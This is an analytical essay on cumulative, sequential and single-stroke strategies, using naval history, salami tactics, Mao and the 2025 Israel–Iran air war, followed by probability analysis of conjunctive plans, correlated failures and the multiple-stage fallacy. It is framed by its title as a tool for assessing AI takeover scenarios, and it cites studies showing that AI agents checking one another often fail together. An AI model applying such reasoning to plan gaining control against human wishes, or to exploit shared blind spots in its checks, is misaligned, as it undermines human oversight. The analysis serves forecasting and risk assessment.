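# Cumulative and single-stroke strategies under uncertainty, and what they imply for AI takeover scenarios

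## Telling cumulative, sequential and single-stroke strategies apart

In a cumulative strategy, an actor takes many small actions, none of which matters much alone, and wins if their total effect grows large enough. Submarine attacks on an enemy's merchant ships are an example, as is much of a long guerrilla war. In a sequential strategy, such as most land campaigns, each successful step makes the next one possible. A single-stroke strategy depends entirely on one action, such as a coup or a surprise attack. Luck, delay and resistance affect these strategies differently, so anyone judging a plan or a forecast needs to know early on which kind it involves. Military writers developed much of this vocabulary, which also applies to scenarios of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes.

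A cumulative strategy consists of many small, independent actions that matter only through their total. Its critical point is the total that decides the outcome, which usually nobody knows in advance. A sequential strategy consists of ordered steps, each depending on the success of the one before. A single-stroke strategy stakes the outcome on one attempt that is too brief for the opponent to respond to and hard to repeat if it fails. Real plans often mix these kinds, and the main difficulty is working out which part of a plan belongs to which kind.

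### Wylie's distinction

The words "cumulative" and "sequential", in this sense, come from Joseph Caldwell Wylie (1911–1993), an American naval officer who fought at Guadalcanal and joined the staff of the Naval War College in 1950. The U.S. Navy was then struggling to justify its existence in the atomic age, according to Heather Venable's review of Wylie's book *Military Strategy*. Hood (2020), in *Rear Admiral Wylie, Jr.’s Approach to Strategy*, writes that Wylie blamed this on the navy's poor grasp of strategy, since officers could not explain what sea power contributed to winning a war. Wylie lectured at the college on the *War in the Pacific* (1951), published the essay "Reflections on the War in the Pacific" in the Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in April 1952, and expanded the argument in *Military Strategy* (1967).

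The 1952 essay explains the defeat of Japan through four strategic decisions. According to the summary by Jones (2025) of the U.S. Army War College, the last concerned the two ways the United States used force. General Douglas MacArthur in the southwest Pacific and Admiral Chester Nimitz in the central Pacific advanced from island to island towards Japan. Wylie called these drives sequential, "a series of discrete steps or actions", each growing out of the one before and depending on it. American submarines attacked Japanese merchant shipping wherever they found it. No sinking depended on an earlier one, yet together they brought Japan close to economic strangulation. Wylie called this effort cumulative. The two efforts ran at the same time and, from day to day, more or less independently.

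The book also contains a rough way to tell sequential and cumulative strategies apart. In a passage reproduced in *Joint Action*, an essay from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), Wylie wrote that if one action in a sequence had gone differently, the rest of the sequence would have had a different pattern. In an accumulation, each action is "no more than a single statistic, an isolated plus or minus". An assessor can test any plan by imagining that one action went differently and working out what would follow. If a submarine misses a freighter in March, the April patrols go ahead as before and the total is one ship lower. But if the landing in the Mariana Islands had failed in June 1944, American heavy bombers would have had no base there from which to reach Japan, and planners would have had to redraw everything that was to come after.

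### The single stroke

Wylie contrasted cumulative strategy with sequential strategy, but he did not contrast either with a single blow. His 1952 essay discusses Pearl Harbor separately, under the earlier decision of how to start a war. He treated such a surprise attack as normal practice for maritime powers, quoting the British naval historian Julian Corbett on the "sudden and secret blow before declaration of war". He meant "cumulative" and "sequential" to describe how a war proceeds once it has begun, so the terms don't cover a plan to settle the conflict at the outset.

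Such a plan is a sequence compressed into one occasion. A coup or a surprise attack still has steps, and the later ones still depend on the earlier, but it lacks the intervals between steps that let each side adjust. In the southwest Pacific, the Japanese had about 100,000 troops dug in at Rabaul. American commanders attacked the base from the air and went around it. In *The Whipsaw at Work*, a paper for the Naval War College, Eno (2018) counts this change of route among the best decisions of the campaign. The commanders could make it because they had time between landings to reconsider their plans. The Japanese used the same time to reinforce and regroup as far as they were able. Compression removes that time for both sides, so the attacker gains surprise but gives up the chance to correct a mistake.

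Pearl Harbor also shows why an assessor has to name the outcome at stake before calling a plan single-stroke. The attack was a single stroke against a fleet, but it was only the opening move in a longer plan against the United States, and that plan failed. Japan had reached its first objectives by early 1942, yet in Wylie's analysis it lacked enough control to keep the war limited, and the United States turned the conflict into something close to an unlimited one. The *Joint Action* essay states, "War rarely allows for a single decisive blow". Part of the reason is that a blow can often settle less than the attacker wants settled.

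### What accumulation can and cannot do

Wylie thought that strategists neglected accumulation, and wanted them to study it and plan for it. But the book claims only that small actions pile up "until at some unknown point" the mass of them may be large enough to be critical. They might never reach that point. Wylie was certain that the submarines had reached it against Japan, but wrote, in a sentence that Eno quotes from the book, "We are not, even today, able to tell precisely when that took place."

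Wylie also held that planners can foresee the course of a sequence better than that of an accumulation. Hood says without qualification that sequential strategies have predictable outcomes and cumulative ones do not. *Military Strategy* makes a slightly narrower claim, that a planner can forecast the results of a sequence with fair accuracy but cannot forecast the specific actions of a cumulative campaign. Nobody can tell which freighter a given submarine will meet, for example, but the monthly total of sinkings may still be fairly steady. The total that will make the enemy give way is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the enemy's reserves, substitutes and stubbornness. Most of the uncertainty in an accumulation is therefore about where the critical point is, and an accurate count so far does little to reduce it.

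The most important doubt was whether accumulation can win a war by itself. Wylie thought that it had not. The French navy's raids on commerce and the German submarine campaigns failed on their own. Cumulative campaigns had often been decisive when they were joined to a sequential strategy and aimed at a critical point in the enemy's structure, and Venable reports Wylie's view that they could decide whether the sequence succeeded. But a few failed campaigns at sea are weak evidence for a general rule, and Wylie's own account of Japan is in some tension with it. In *Maritime Strategy*, a lecture given five months after the essay, Wylie (1952) said that economic suffocation was the main instrument that forced Japan to acquiesce. The two positions are compatible, because the lecture also treats control of the sea as the necessary first phase of any maritime strategy, and fleets had to fight for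 that control. Still, the case of Japan suggests that accumulation can exert most of the pressure in a war, even if it depends on something else to make that possible.

Lukas Milevski gave the rule a theoretical basis in a 2012 article on Wylie, which CIMSEC excerpts at length. In Milevski's account, sequential strategy uses the ability of force to "take and protect", while cumulative strategy uses its ability to inflict damage. An army can occupy and hold a province, whereas a submarine or a guerrilla band can only stop others from using the sea or the roads safely. Cumulative action thus denies the opponent control without gaining it, and an opponent who refuses to accept the result can keep refusing. Milevski classed air power, sea power, space and cyber operations and guerrilla warfare as cumulative, and only conventional land power as sequential.

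The claim that accumulation never decides anything alone is persuasive when what accumulates is damage, but much weaker when each small action acquires something. An investor who buys a company's shares a few at a time ends up owning the company without any separate final step. Building border fences, settlements and artificial islands is more like buying shares than sinking freighters. Before applying the claim outside naval war, an assessor should therefore check whether each small action harms the opponent or adds to what the actor holds.

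James Holmes, who teaches strategy at the Naval War College, has a phrase for Wylie's idea: war by statistics. Plotting a cumulative campaign on a chart, according to Holmes, in *Cumulative Warfare*, is like dipping one's fingers in paint and splattering it on the paper. The marks do not connect, and few of them are large. Holmes explains the effect with a formula borrowed from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz:

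strength = material resources × resolve

A campaign that halves both resources and resolve leaves a quarter of the original strength, and one that drives either to zero leaves nothing. The formula is more an illustration than a measurement, since resolve has no unit, but it shows why accumulation so often disappoints. Sinking a merchant ship or bombing a factory has little shock effect, so resources may fall for a long time while resolve stays the same. Holmes reads Wylie as treating cumulative strategy either as the choice of an actor too weak for a sequential strategy or as a marginal supplement to one.

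During the air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, commentators complained that the Pentagon could not track its progress. In Holmes's view, a count of dead fighters would not have helped much, because the group was recruiting. Coalition planners needed the difference between the rate at which they inflicted losses and the rate at which the group replaced them. This is the net rate, the average gain per action or period after subtracting losses and the opponent's countermeasures. When it is negative, more of the same action moves the total away from the critical point. Some cumulative efforts have no critical point. Holmes notes that police and fire departments never disband, because they answer one call after another and hold a problem down without ever ending it.

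### Five tests

An assessor can ask five questions about a plan, based on Wylie's definition and the later commentary. The table gives the expected answers for a pure example of each kind of strategy.

| Question | Cumulative | Sequential | Single stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does order matter? | No | Yes | Yes, within the one occasion |
| Does one failure end the plan? | No, it lowers the total | It blocks later steps until someone repairs or reroutes the plan | Usually |
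| Does the result depend only on a total? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the actor try again? | Yes, all the time | Often, at the step that failed | Rarely |
| Does failure alert the opponent? | A little at a time | Yes, with time left to respond | Yes, at once |

To check whether order matters, the assessor can swap two actions and see if the plan still makes sense. Two submarine patrols could be swapped, but the bombing of Japan from the Marianas had to come after the landing there.

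The question about totals is the easiest to get wrong, because almost any activity can be counted. A count is evidence of a cumulative strategy only if reaching some total would produce the result, whatever route the actor took to get there; otherwise it only records effort. American commanders in Vietnam counted bodies, and Holmes cites that war as the one that discredited the practice.

Whether the actor can try again depends on what the attempt uses up. Holmes (2014) examined the proposal to shock an opponent with a maximum escalation of violence and asked what the attacker would do next if the opponent did not yield. The attacker has presumably already gone as high as its means or its politics allow. It can look for new targets, but these are the ones it missed or passed over before, and it returns to the gradual campaign that the shock was supposed to make unnecessary. By contrast, Britain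 could keep making new attempts in its war against Napoleon, which Wylie used as a model in the *Maritime Strategy* lecture. Britain landed armies at weak points around the edge of Napoleon's empire, withdrew them when he countered in strength, and never committed itself to one military plan for winning, so an expedition could fail without losing Britain the war.

Whether an action alerts the opponent deserves the most attention, because it can change the answers to the other questions. The actions in a cumulative strategy are independent only as long as the opponent does not learn from one of them how to stop the rest. If attacks on shipping provoke the enemy into sailing in convoys, every later patrol has worse odds. A successful action can alert the opponent as easily as a failed one, so the assessor should consider both. However, Milevski thought that officers trained to look for battles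 and breakthroughs have no framework for a cumulative threat, and so misjudge who is hurting whom. If so, a cumulative strategy can make a lot of progress before anyone responds to it, even when every action is in plain view.

The tests often conflict, usually because the plan has layers. It then helps to apply the tests to each layer separately.

### Salami tactics and the fait accompli

The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted in the late 1940s that he had beaten domestic rivals by goading them into expelling one part of their membership after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, in which a power could begin an intrusion "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and enlarge it in imperceptible steps. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of expansion in the shadow of major war, defines the method as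 the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a deliberate change to the status quo made without the adversary's prior consent. The adversary must then either accept the change or take on the burden and risk of reversing it.

The study models each slice as a two-stage decision. The state acts or holds back, and if it acts, the rival accepts or retaliates. The rival should accept if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it expects to save by trying to undo the change. The state should act if its expected gains, allowing for the chance of failure, exceed what it would lose through the act itself and the likely punishment. Five conditions therefore favour slicing: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, reversal is unlikely, the state loses little by acting,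 the rival has little fear of further slices, and the state expects to gain a lot from them.

Salami tactics look cumulative on three of the tests. The gains add up, no single slice is worth a war, and a state that fails in one place can often try in another, perhaps having learned something about what its rival cares about. But the slices are not independent. The rival's response to each slice depends partly on its fear of later ones, and every slice gives it more reason for fear. *Salami Tactics* warns that the more frequent and brazen a state's faits accomplis are, the more it appears to have aims that would justify real sacrifice to stop. The rival is therefore more likely to resist the tenth slice than the first, even if both are the same size. A single misjudged slice can also provoke the costly retaliation that the method is meant to avoid, whereas a submarine captain who misses a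 freighter runs no such risk. Salami tactics are best classed as a cumulative strategy that is vulnerable to the rival's suspicion.

They are also the clearest counterexample to Milevski's limit. China's patrols and construction around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, one of the study's examples, take and hold positions without an army following to turn damage into control.

The fait accompli on its own is harder to classify, because the term describes how someone acts, not how much is at stake. A standard example, cited by the defence magazine War on the Rocks, is Gamal Abdel Nasser's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which took the whole canal in one act and without coercion. Most territorial cases are smaller. *Salami Tactics* cites a finding by the political scientist Dan Altman that, since the First World War, territorial gains by fait accompli have outnumbered gains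 by coercive threat by about nine to one. This ratio doesn't measure how often a fait accompli succeeds. Altman has since assembled data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the resulting book, reports that before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, while challengers today more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war.

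Altman also finds that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. This complicates classification, because an actor may believe it is taking one slice among many, with little at risk, and then discover that it has risked everything on that one seizure. Whether a seizure was one slice or a single stroke depends partly on the response, which the actor does not control and the assessor can only estimate.

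### Mao's protracted war

Mao Zedong's theory of revolutionary war was the newest of the four theories of war that Wylie surveyed in 1967, and the one that fitted least well with Western habits. Clausewitz's followers looked for great battles between massed armies, but Mao wrote that there is no such thing as a decisive battle in guerrilla warfare, and he gave the main role to small units acting independently. The Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap, who applied the theory against France, thought it necessary "to accumulate thousands of small victories". Wylie therefore classed the theory as mainly cumulative.

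*Military Strategy* separates the guerrilla part of the effort, which is cumulative, from the political part, which is sequential. The political part begins with a small group of fervent believers, who win over and indoctrinate a rural population. From that base, the movement combines guerrilla raids with political, social and economic warfare against the government. If this succeeds, organised hostility spreads, the old government collapses, and the movement's own apparatus replaces it. The order of these stages is fixed, because the movement needs a rural base to hide its fighters and an apparatus of its own to replace the government.

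The tests give clear results when applied to each layer separately. The guerrilla fighting is cumulative, because a lost skirmish takes away only a few men and a little of the total, while the political work is sequential, because failing to win over the villages stops everything that was to follow. Mao's victory is therefore consistent with Wylie's rule that accumulation does not win alone, since the political sequence provided a way to turn a worn-down government into a new state. The combination was still hard to fight. Writing during the Vietnam War, Wylie wondered whether a sequential strategy could defeat a cumulative one of this type, or whether the United States would have to develop a cumulative strategy of its own. Venable highlights this question from the book.

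### Israel's air war on Iran in 2025

A recent case also combines sequential and cumulative strategies, but in a different arrangement. Layton (2026), in *Applying Wylie’s Cumulative and Sequential Patterns to Air Operations*, interprets Israel's twelve-day air war on Iran in 2025 as the fourth step of a sequence. Israel first reduced the threat from Gaza, then the threat from Hezbollah in Lebanon, then Syria's air defences, and only then attacked Iran. Each step removed an obstacle to the next, and the air force carried out each step through many separate sorties.

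The defence against Iranian ballistic missiles shows the cumulative layer. Each side was wearing down the other's stock, and the outcome depended on whether Iran's launchers or the defenders' interceptors ran down faster. Israeli aircraft and drones hunted for launchers and put some 400 of about 500 out of action in twelve days. Iran had seemed able to fire more than 200 missiles a day, but averaged about 50. American and Israeli interceptors stopped about 85 percent of those, and the remaining seven or eight a day either got through or were allowed to fall in empty country. No single launcher mattered much, but the total mattered a great deal because interceptors were running low. At 200 missiles a day the defenders would have faced about four times as many, and Layton thinks the supply of interceptors might have run out and left Israeli cities defenceless.

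The Syrian step shows that speed alone does not make an operation a single stroke. When the Assad regime fell in December 2024, the Israeli air force carried out some 350 attacks on 320 targets within a day and destroyed about 90 percent of Syria's medium-altitude missile batteries. The operation was sudden, planned in advance and over quickly, but it counts as a very fast accumulation. No attack depended much on the others, and with the Syrian state in collapse, a battery that survived the first day could have been hit on the second.

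Layton's case for a sequence is weaker than the case for the layer beneath it. The steps plausibly had to come in roughly this order, since aircraft could not pass freely over Syria while its air defences stood. Layton also credits Israel with patience, persistence and long-term planning over several years. But a civil war brought down the Syrian government, and Israel had prepared for that but did not have to cause it. Anyone looking back from the last event can make the earlier ones look like steps towards it. The order of events may matter even if nobody planned them as a set, and a forecaster who mistakes order for planning will overrate how reliably an actor could do the same again.

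### Build-up and strike

In Layton's case and in Mao's, accumulation serves a sequence. Eno describes a related pattern in the Pacific, sequential operations with cumulative effects, and proposes it as a type that Wylie missed. The capture of the Marianas was a step in a sequence, and its main result was a cumulative campaign of bombing and minelaying, which American aircraft flew from the islands for months.

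A plan can also accumulate strength first and end in a single stroke, which makes it a build-up and strike. Wylie came close to describing this in the 1952 lecture, which presents the use of sea power as a combination of "general slow stiflings with a few critical thrusts". Wylie observed that the thrusts are spectacular and draw the attention, but would not be critical without the slow tightening that makes them possible.

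The end of the Pacific war resembles a build-up and strike, but it fails one of the tests because the United States could have fought on without the bombs. After years of attrition, it dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within a few days. American leaders could not be sure that the bombs would work or that Japan would surrender if they did, and using two would exhaust the available stock. Eno stresses that President Truman therefore had to be ready to finish the war by other means, with invasion and blockade both still open. If the bombs had not brought surrender, the war would have continued and the United States would probably still have won. In a true build-up and strike, the actor commits everything it has gathered to one attempt and is unlikely to get another chance.

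From outside, the first phase of a build-up and strike can look exactly like a cumulative strategy, because both add up small gains. To tell them apart, an assessor has to work out what the accumulated gains are meant to achieve. Reaching the critical point decides the outcome in a cumulative strategy, but in a build-up and strike it only makes the strike possible, and the strike can still fail. The opponent can also notice the build-up and respond before the strike, a risk that a surprise attack without a build-up mostly avoids.

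## Calculating how much chance matters to each kind

When a build-up is followed by a strike, chance affects the two phases differently. The strike succeeds only if several things go right at once, so their probabilities multiply. The build-up only has to reach a large enough total, so good and bad luck can cancel out. Either calculation can be badly wrong if one cause affects several events. When each gain helps produce the next, the effects of luck multiply over time, and a plan with a favourable average outcome can ruin almost everyone who follows it.

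### Multiplying the odds of a single stroke

Most single strokes are conjunctive plans, which succeed only if every one of several conditions holds. The odds of such a plan are the product of the conditional odds of its conditions. For three conditions:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The assessor estimates the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones on the list have held, then multiplies the estimates together. Ten conditions at 90% each give a combined probability of about 35%, and ten at 95% each give about 60%. The table shows how fast the product changes.

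| Odds of each condition | 5 conditions | 10 conditions | 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Few people can tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance by judgement alone, yet a plan that needs ten conditions to hold will probably fail if each has a 90% chance and probably work if each has a 95% chance. How far off the plan's estimated odds are depends on whether the assessor's errors lean the same way. Suppose the assessor gives each of the ten conditions a 90% chance, give or take five points. If every estimate is five points too high, the plan's true odds are 20%, and if every estimate is five points too low, they are 60%. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the true odds will usually be within about six points of 35%. An assessor who generally overrates the actor's competence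 will therefore be much further off than one who makes scattered mistakes.

Analysts also describe AI scenarios as lists of conditions. For example, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists six linked conditions for a fast catastrophe.

A sequential strategy follows the same rule, but its actor can often repeat a failed step or find a way around it. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. With one try at each step, the whole plan has a 35% chance. If the actor can retry each failed step once, again with a 90% chance, each step's chance rises to 99% and the whole plan's to 90%. The American commanders who went around Rabaul had this kind of second chance, which a single-stroke strategy mostly lacks.

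### Backup routes and shared causes

An actor can still prepare backups before a single stroke, and the arithmetic is then the same as for a second try. If two routes to the same condition each have a 90% chance of working and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But if half of each route's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about 5% of the time. A plan that needs ten such conditions then has a 58% chance of success. That is better than the 35% it would have without backups, but much worse than the 90% the actor would expect if it assumed independent failures.

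Safety engineers look for these shared causes systematically. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes a program for this work, gives the example of an aircraft engine that bursts and throws debris through several components at once. Each component may rarely fail on its own, but multiplying their separate failure rates would not account for the burst.

A backup that looks like a separate check can still often fail for the same reasons as the system it backs up. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks through pairs of AI agents, in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Some of this overlap could come from the handoff, since one agent's bad work can spoil the next agent's. However, replacing one agent's model with a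 different one reduced the overlap significantly, so shared blind spots explain part of it. Choosing a different model from another company did not reduce the overlap significantly further.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on a list of conditions that must all hold. For two conditions, Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the probability of both holding equals the product of their separate probabilities plus their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together. If good weather makes each of ten conditions likely and bad weather ruins them all, the plan needs one piece of luck instead of ten. Its chance of success could then be close to 90%, even though multiplying ten separate estimates of 90% gives 35%. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. A plot that needs both wide participation and secrecy is less likely to succeed than the two separate estimates suggest,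 because every new participant might talk.

The range of possible answers is wide when the assessor knows only the separate odds. Classical bounds, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* applies to chains of agents, put the chance that all the conditions hold between these limits:

- at most, the odds of the least likely condition
- at least, the sum of the odds minus one less than the number of conditions, or zero if that is negative

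If a plan needs ten conditions to hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the plan's chance of success can be anywhere from zero to 90%. It is zero if each condition fails in a different tenth of cases, so that one always fails, and 90% if the conditions always fail together. If each condition has a 95% chance, the range is 50% to 95%.

Knowing how often each pair of conditions holds together narrows the possible range for the probability that all of them hold, but does not always determine it. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two cases in which each of three components succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together about 47% of the time. All three succeed together 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other. If an analyst fits the wrong model to such data, collecting more of the same data will not reveal the mistake, because the margin of error will shrink around the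 wrong answer.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that breaking an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities misleads people more often than it helps. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who do this tend to use unconditional probabilities, overlook other routes to the same result, and avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a motivated sceptic can make anything look improbable by adding stages.

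Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance overall. After Trump had passed four stages, the same 50% estimates for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%.

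A small model shows how multiplying unconditional odds can produce this gap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage with 95% probability, and a 90% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with 45% probability. Averaged over the two possibilities, the odds at every stage are 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But the chance of passing all six is 8%, about five times the product of the six averages. After four passes, the candidate is probably a strong one, and the chance of passing the last two is 68%, close to the markets' estimate. Multiplying the six averages ignores the evidence each pass provides about the candidate's strength.

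The same model also shows a limit to the objection, since a chance of 8% is still low. Yudkowsky grants that a low initial estimate "might not have been crazy". One surprising result also doesn't prove that multiplication caused the error. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later said the main mistake was instead that the early odds for Trump had not come from a statistical model.

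Omitting alternative routes also makes an estimate too low. If a plan has a 35% chance of success and an independent alternative has a 20% chance, at least one of them succeeds 48% of the time. An assessor who considers only the obvious route would put the actor's chance of success at 35%. Reluctance to use high probabilities can cause a larger error. If a ten-stage plan has a 50% chance of success, its average stage must have a conditional probability of about 93%. A forecaster who thinks it overconfident to go above 80% for any stage will arrive at 11% or less for the whole plan.

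The blogger Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would succeed. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that the probabilities were conditional, each assuming that the earlier stages had succeeded. For instance, Kaufman had thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a society that got so far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine early successes vividly enough to revise the later odds, and that the first version of the estimate had left too much room for unspecified "other" failures. But Kaufman saw no alternative route with a serious chance of success, and still thought the method good in general.

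Kaufman's example of success is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. Funnels support the product rule, but they are an easy case. A company measures each rate among people who reached that step, so the rates are already conditional. It can also observe thousands of people, while no one can observe thousands of attempts at an unprecedented coup. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This recollection is useful, but it doesn't measure how well the method performed.

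Psychologists have documented an error in the other direction. In one experiment, people read a description of a woman named Linda and judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports that experts and statistically trained people make this mistake too. One explanation is that people average the probabilities of the parts instead of multiplying them. The review cites a simulation in which averaging often did as well as multiplying when the component probabilities were uncertain, but that can hardly hold for long lists, because if each condition has a 90% chance, the average stays at 90% however many conditions the plan has.

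The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many routes to an outcome can exaggerate its odds, just as listing many stages can understate them. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same unlikely assumption, the true chance may be barely more than 10%.

The objection therefore applies to careless inputs rather than to the product rule, and there is no good evidence that staged estimates are too low on the whole. An assessor can guard against the errors by going through the stages in order and asking at each one what the earlier successes would have revealed about the actor. Another useful check is to estimate the outcome directly and look for the reason if the two answers disagree. With Silver's six stages, an assessor who did this would have had to ask why a candidate who had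 already got through four stages should still face even odds at the fifth.

### Adding up many independent actions

In a cumulative strategy, no particular action has to succeed. If an actor takes n independent actions, each with probability p of success, the expected number of successes and its typical spread are:

expected total = n × p

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

About two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the expected total, and about 95% fall within two. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of actions, n, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. Four times as many actions bring four times the expected successes but only twice the standard deviation, so the variation due to chance becomes a smaller fraction of the total as n grows. An actor who places one large stake instead of many small ones gives up this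 benefit.

Suppose an actor takes 400 independent actions, each with a 50% chance of success, and wins if at least 180 succeed. The expected number of successes is 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so the actor loses only if the total falls more than two standard deviations below the expected number. Its chance of winning is therefore about 98%, even though nobody can predict which actions will succeed.

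Now suppose that the chance per action is 45%. The expected total falls to 180, exactly the number required, and the chance of winning falls to about 52%. An error in the critical point has the same effect. If the actor was right about the 50% but needs 200 successes instead of 180, the chance of winning is again about 52%. So a cumulative plan can be as sensitive to small errors as a conjunctive one, but only when the expected total is close to the critical point. At 55% per action, the chance of winning exceeds 99.9%, so mistaking 55% for 60% barely changes the estimate.

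The table below varies the size of the campaign while keeping the required share of successes at 45%. The last column adds a slight correlation between actions.

| Actions | Successes required | 50% each, independent | 45% each, independent | 40% each, independent | 50% each, correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 79% | 56% | 31% | 68% |
| 400 | 180 | 98% | 52% | 2% | 67% |
| 4,000 | 1,800 | Over 99.9% | 51% | Under 0.1% | 67% |

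The more actions a campaign includes, the more certain it is that the actor's average success rate will decide the outcome. An actor with a 40% success rate has a fair chance of winning by luck over 40 actions and practically none over 4,000. Prolonging a campaign therefore helps only an actor whose success rate is high enough to win on average, and such an actor will almost certainly win if the campaign is large enough.

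The French mathematician Condorcet applied this reasoning to voting in 1785. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the better of two options, a majority of a large electorate will almost certainly pick it. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) derives the result from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent trials tends toward its expected value. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of an electorate of 1,001 is right about 99.9% of the time.

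For a build-up followed by a strike, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. If the build-up has a 98% chance of success and the strike needs ten conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, the overall chance is 34%. Almost all the risk lies in the strike, and a longer build-up helps only if it makes those conditions more likely to be met.

### Correlated failures

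The last column of the table shows what happens when the actions are not quite independent. Correlated failures do not average out, because they share a cause and tend to happen together. A correlation of 0 between two actions means that the result of one gives no information about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they always turn out alike. If each action has a 50% chance of success, a correlation of 0.05 means that when one succeeds, another's chance rises to 52.5%. That difference is too small to notice when comparing two actions, but it reduces the 400-action campaign's chance of success from 98% to about 67%.

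The effect is so large because 400 actions form almost 80,000 pairs, and every pair adds a little to the spread. If ρ is the correlation between each pair, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 400 actions and a correlation of 0.05, the bracket comes to about 21, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 46. The effect is the same as if the success rate for the whole campaign were uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, with 60% of actions succeeding in campaigns against poor defences and 40% in campaigns against good ones. Within any one campaign, the luck of individual actions still averages out, but the actor faces only one set of defences, so luck in how good they are does not.

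Dividing the number of actions by the same bracket gives the number of independent actions whose average result would be equally uncertain. This measure comes from survey statistics, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of AI agents. In the example, 400 actions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. As long as the correlation stays constant, this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here, so a campaign ten times larger still has a 67% chance.

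Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 agents answer questions, read one another's answers and revise their own. The final answers of a team of 30 were only about as diverse as those of 1.2 independent agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on harder arithmetic problems. Mixing agents from different model families lowered the correlation between answers, but changing how the agents communicated did not raise the limit on the number of independent agents a team could match. That limit also rises or disappears if correlation falls as the group grows. For a cumulative campaign, the variety of actions is therefore more informative than their number. A thousand uses of one method share the same weakness, but an actor who adds new methods and places may gain something close to independent attempts.

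An average can also mislead when outcomes are correlated, even if the individual odds are correct. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be independent as well as right more than half the time on average. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* describes an electorate in which all voters share a reliability drawn at random from a range, such as 10% to 100%. Each voter is right 55% of the time on average, as in the example with 1,001 independent voters, but the majority is right only when the shared reliability is above 50%. The majority is therefore right no more than about 56% of the time, however many people vote.

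A shared shock in a campaign at sea might be a new convoy system, a broken code or a fault in every torpedo. An actor with a large margin can survive a moderate shock. If the 400-action campaign had needed only 100 successes, its chance of success would still have been about 99% with a correlation of 0.05.

### Predicting details, averages and timing

The details, average and timing of a cumulative campaign can each be predictable or unpredictable, independently of the others. Even if the details are as unpredictable as Wylie thought, an assessor who knows the average can compare it with the critical point and may then be able to say whether the campaign will succeed, but not when.

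An actor that gains one unit with probability 55% and loses one with probability 45% each time it acts will gain an average of 0.1 units per action. If it can continue indefinitely, it is certain to get 20 units ahead eventually. The expected wait is 200 actions (20 divided by 0.1), but the standard deviation is about 140. Nearly a quarter of such campaigns reach that lead within 100 actions, and about one in twelve needs more than 400. Two assessors could therefore agree about the actor's strength and the eventual winner but still disagree by years about when it will win.

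Timing becomes harder to predict when nobody knows the critical point. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 40 units, the expected wait ranges from 100 to 400 actions, even before accounting for chance. An actor with a deadline must reach the critical point before its money, its allies or its voters' patience runs out. A forecast that an accumulation will eventually succeed is therefore incomplete unless the actor can wait that long.

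Conversely, it may be easy to predict when a single stroke will be decided but hard to predict whether it will succeed. An observer who learns the day of an attack still has to multiply the probabilities of all the conditions it depends on to estimate its chance of success.

### When gains and losses compound

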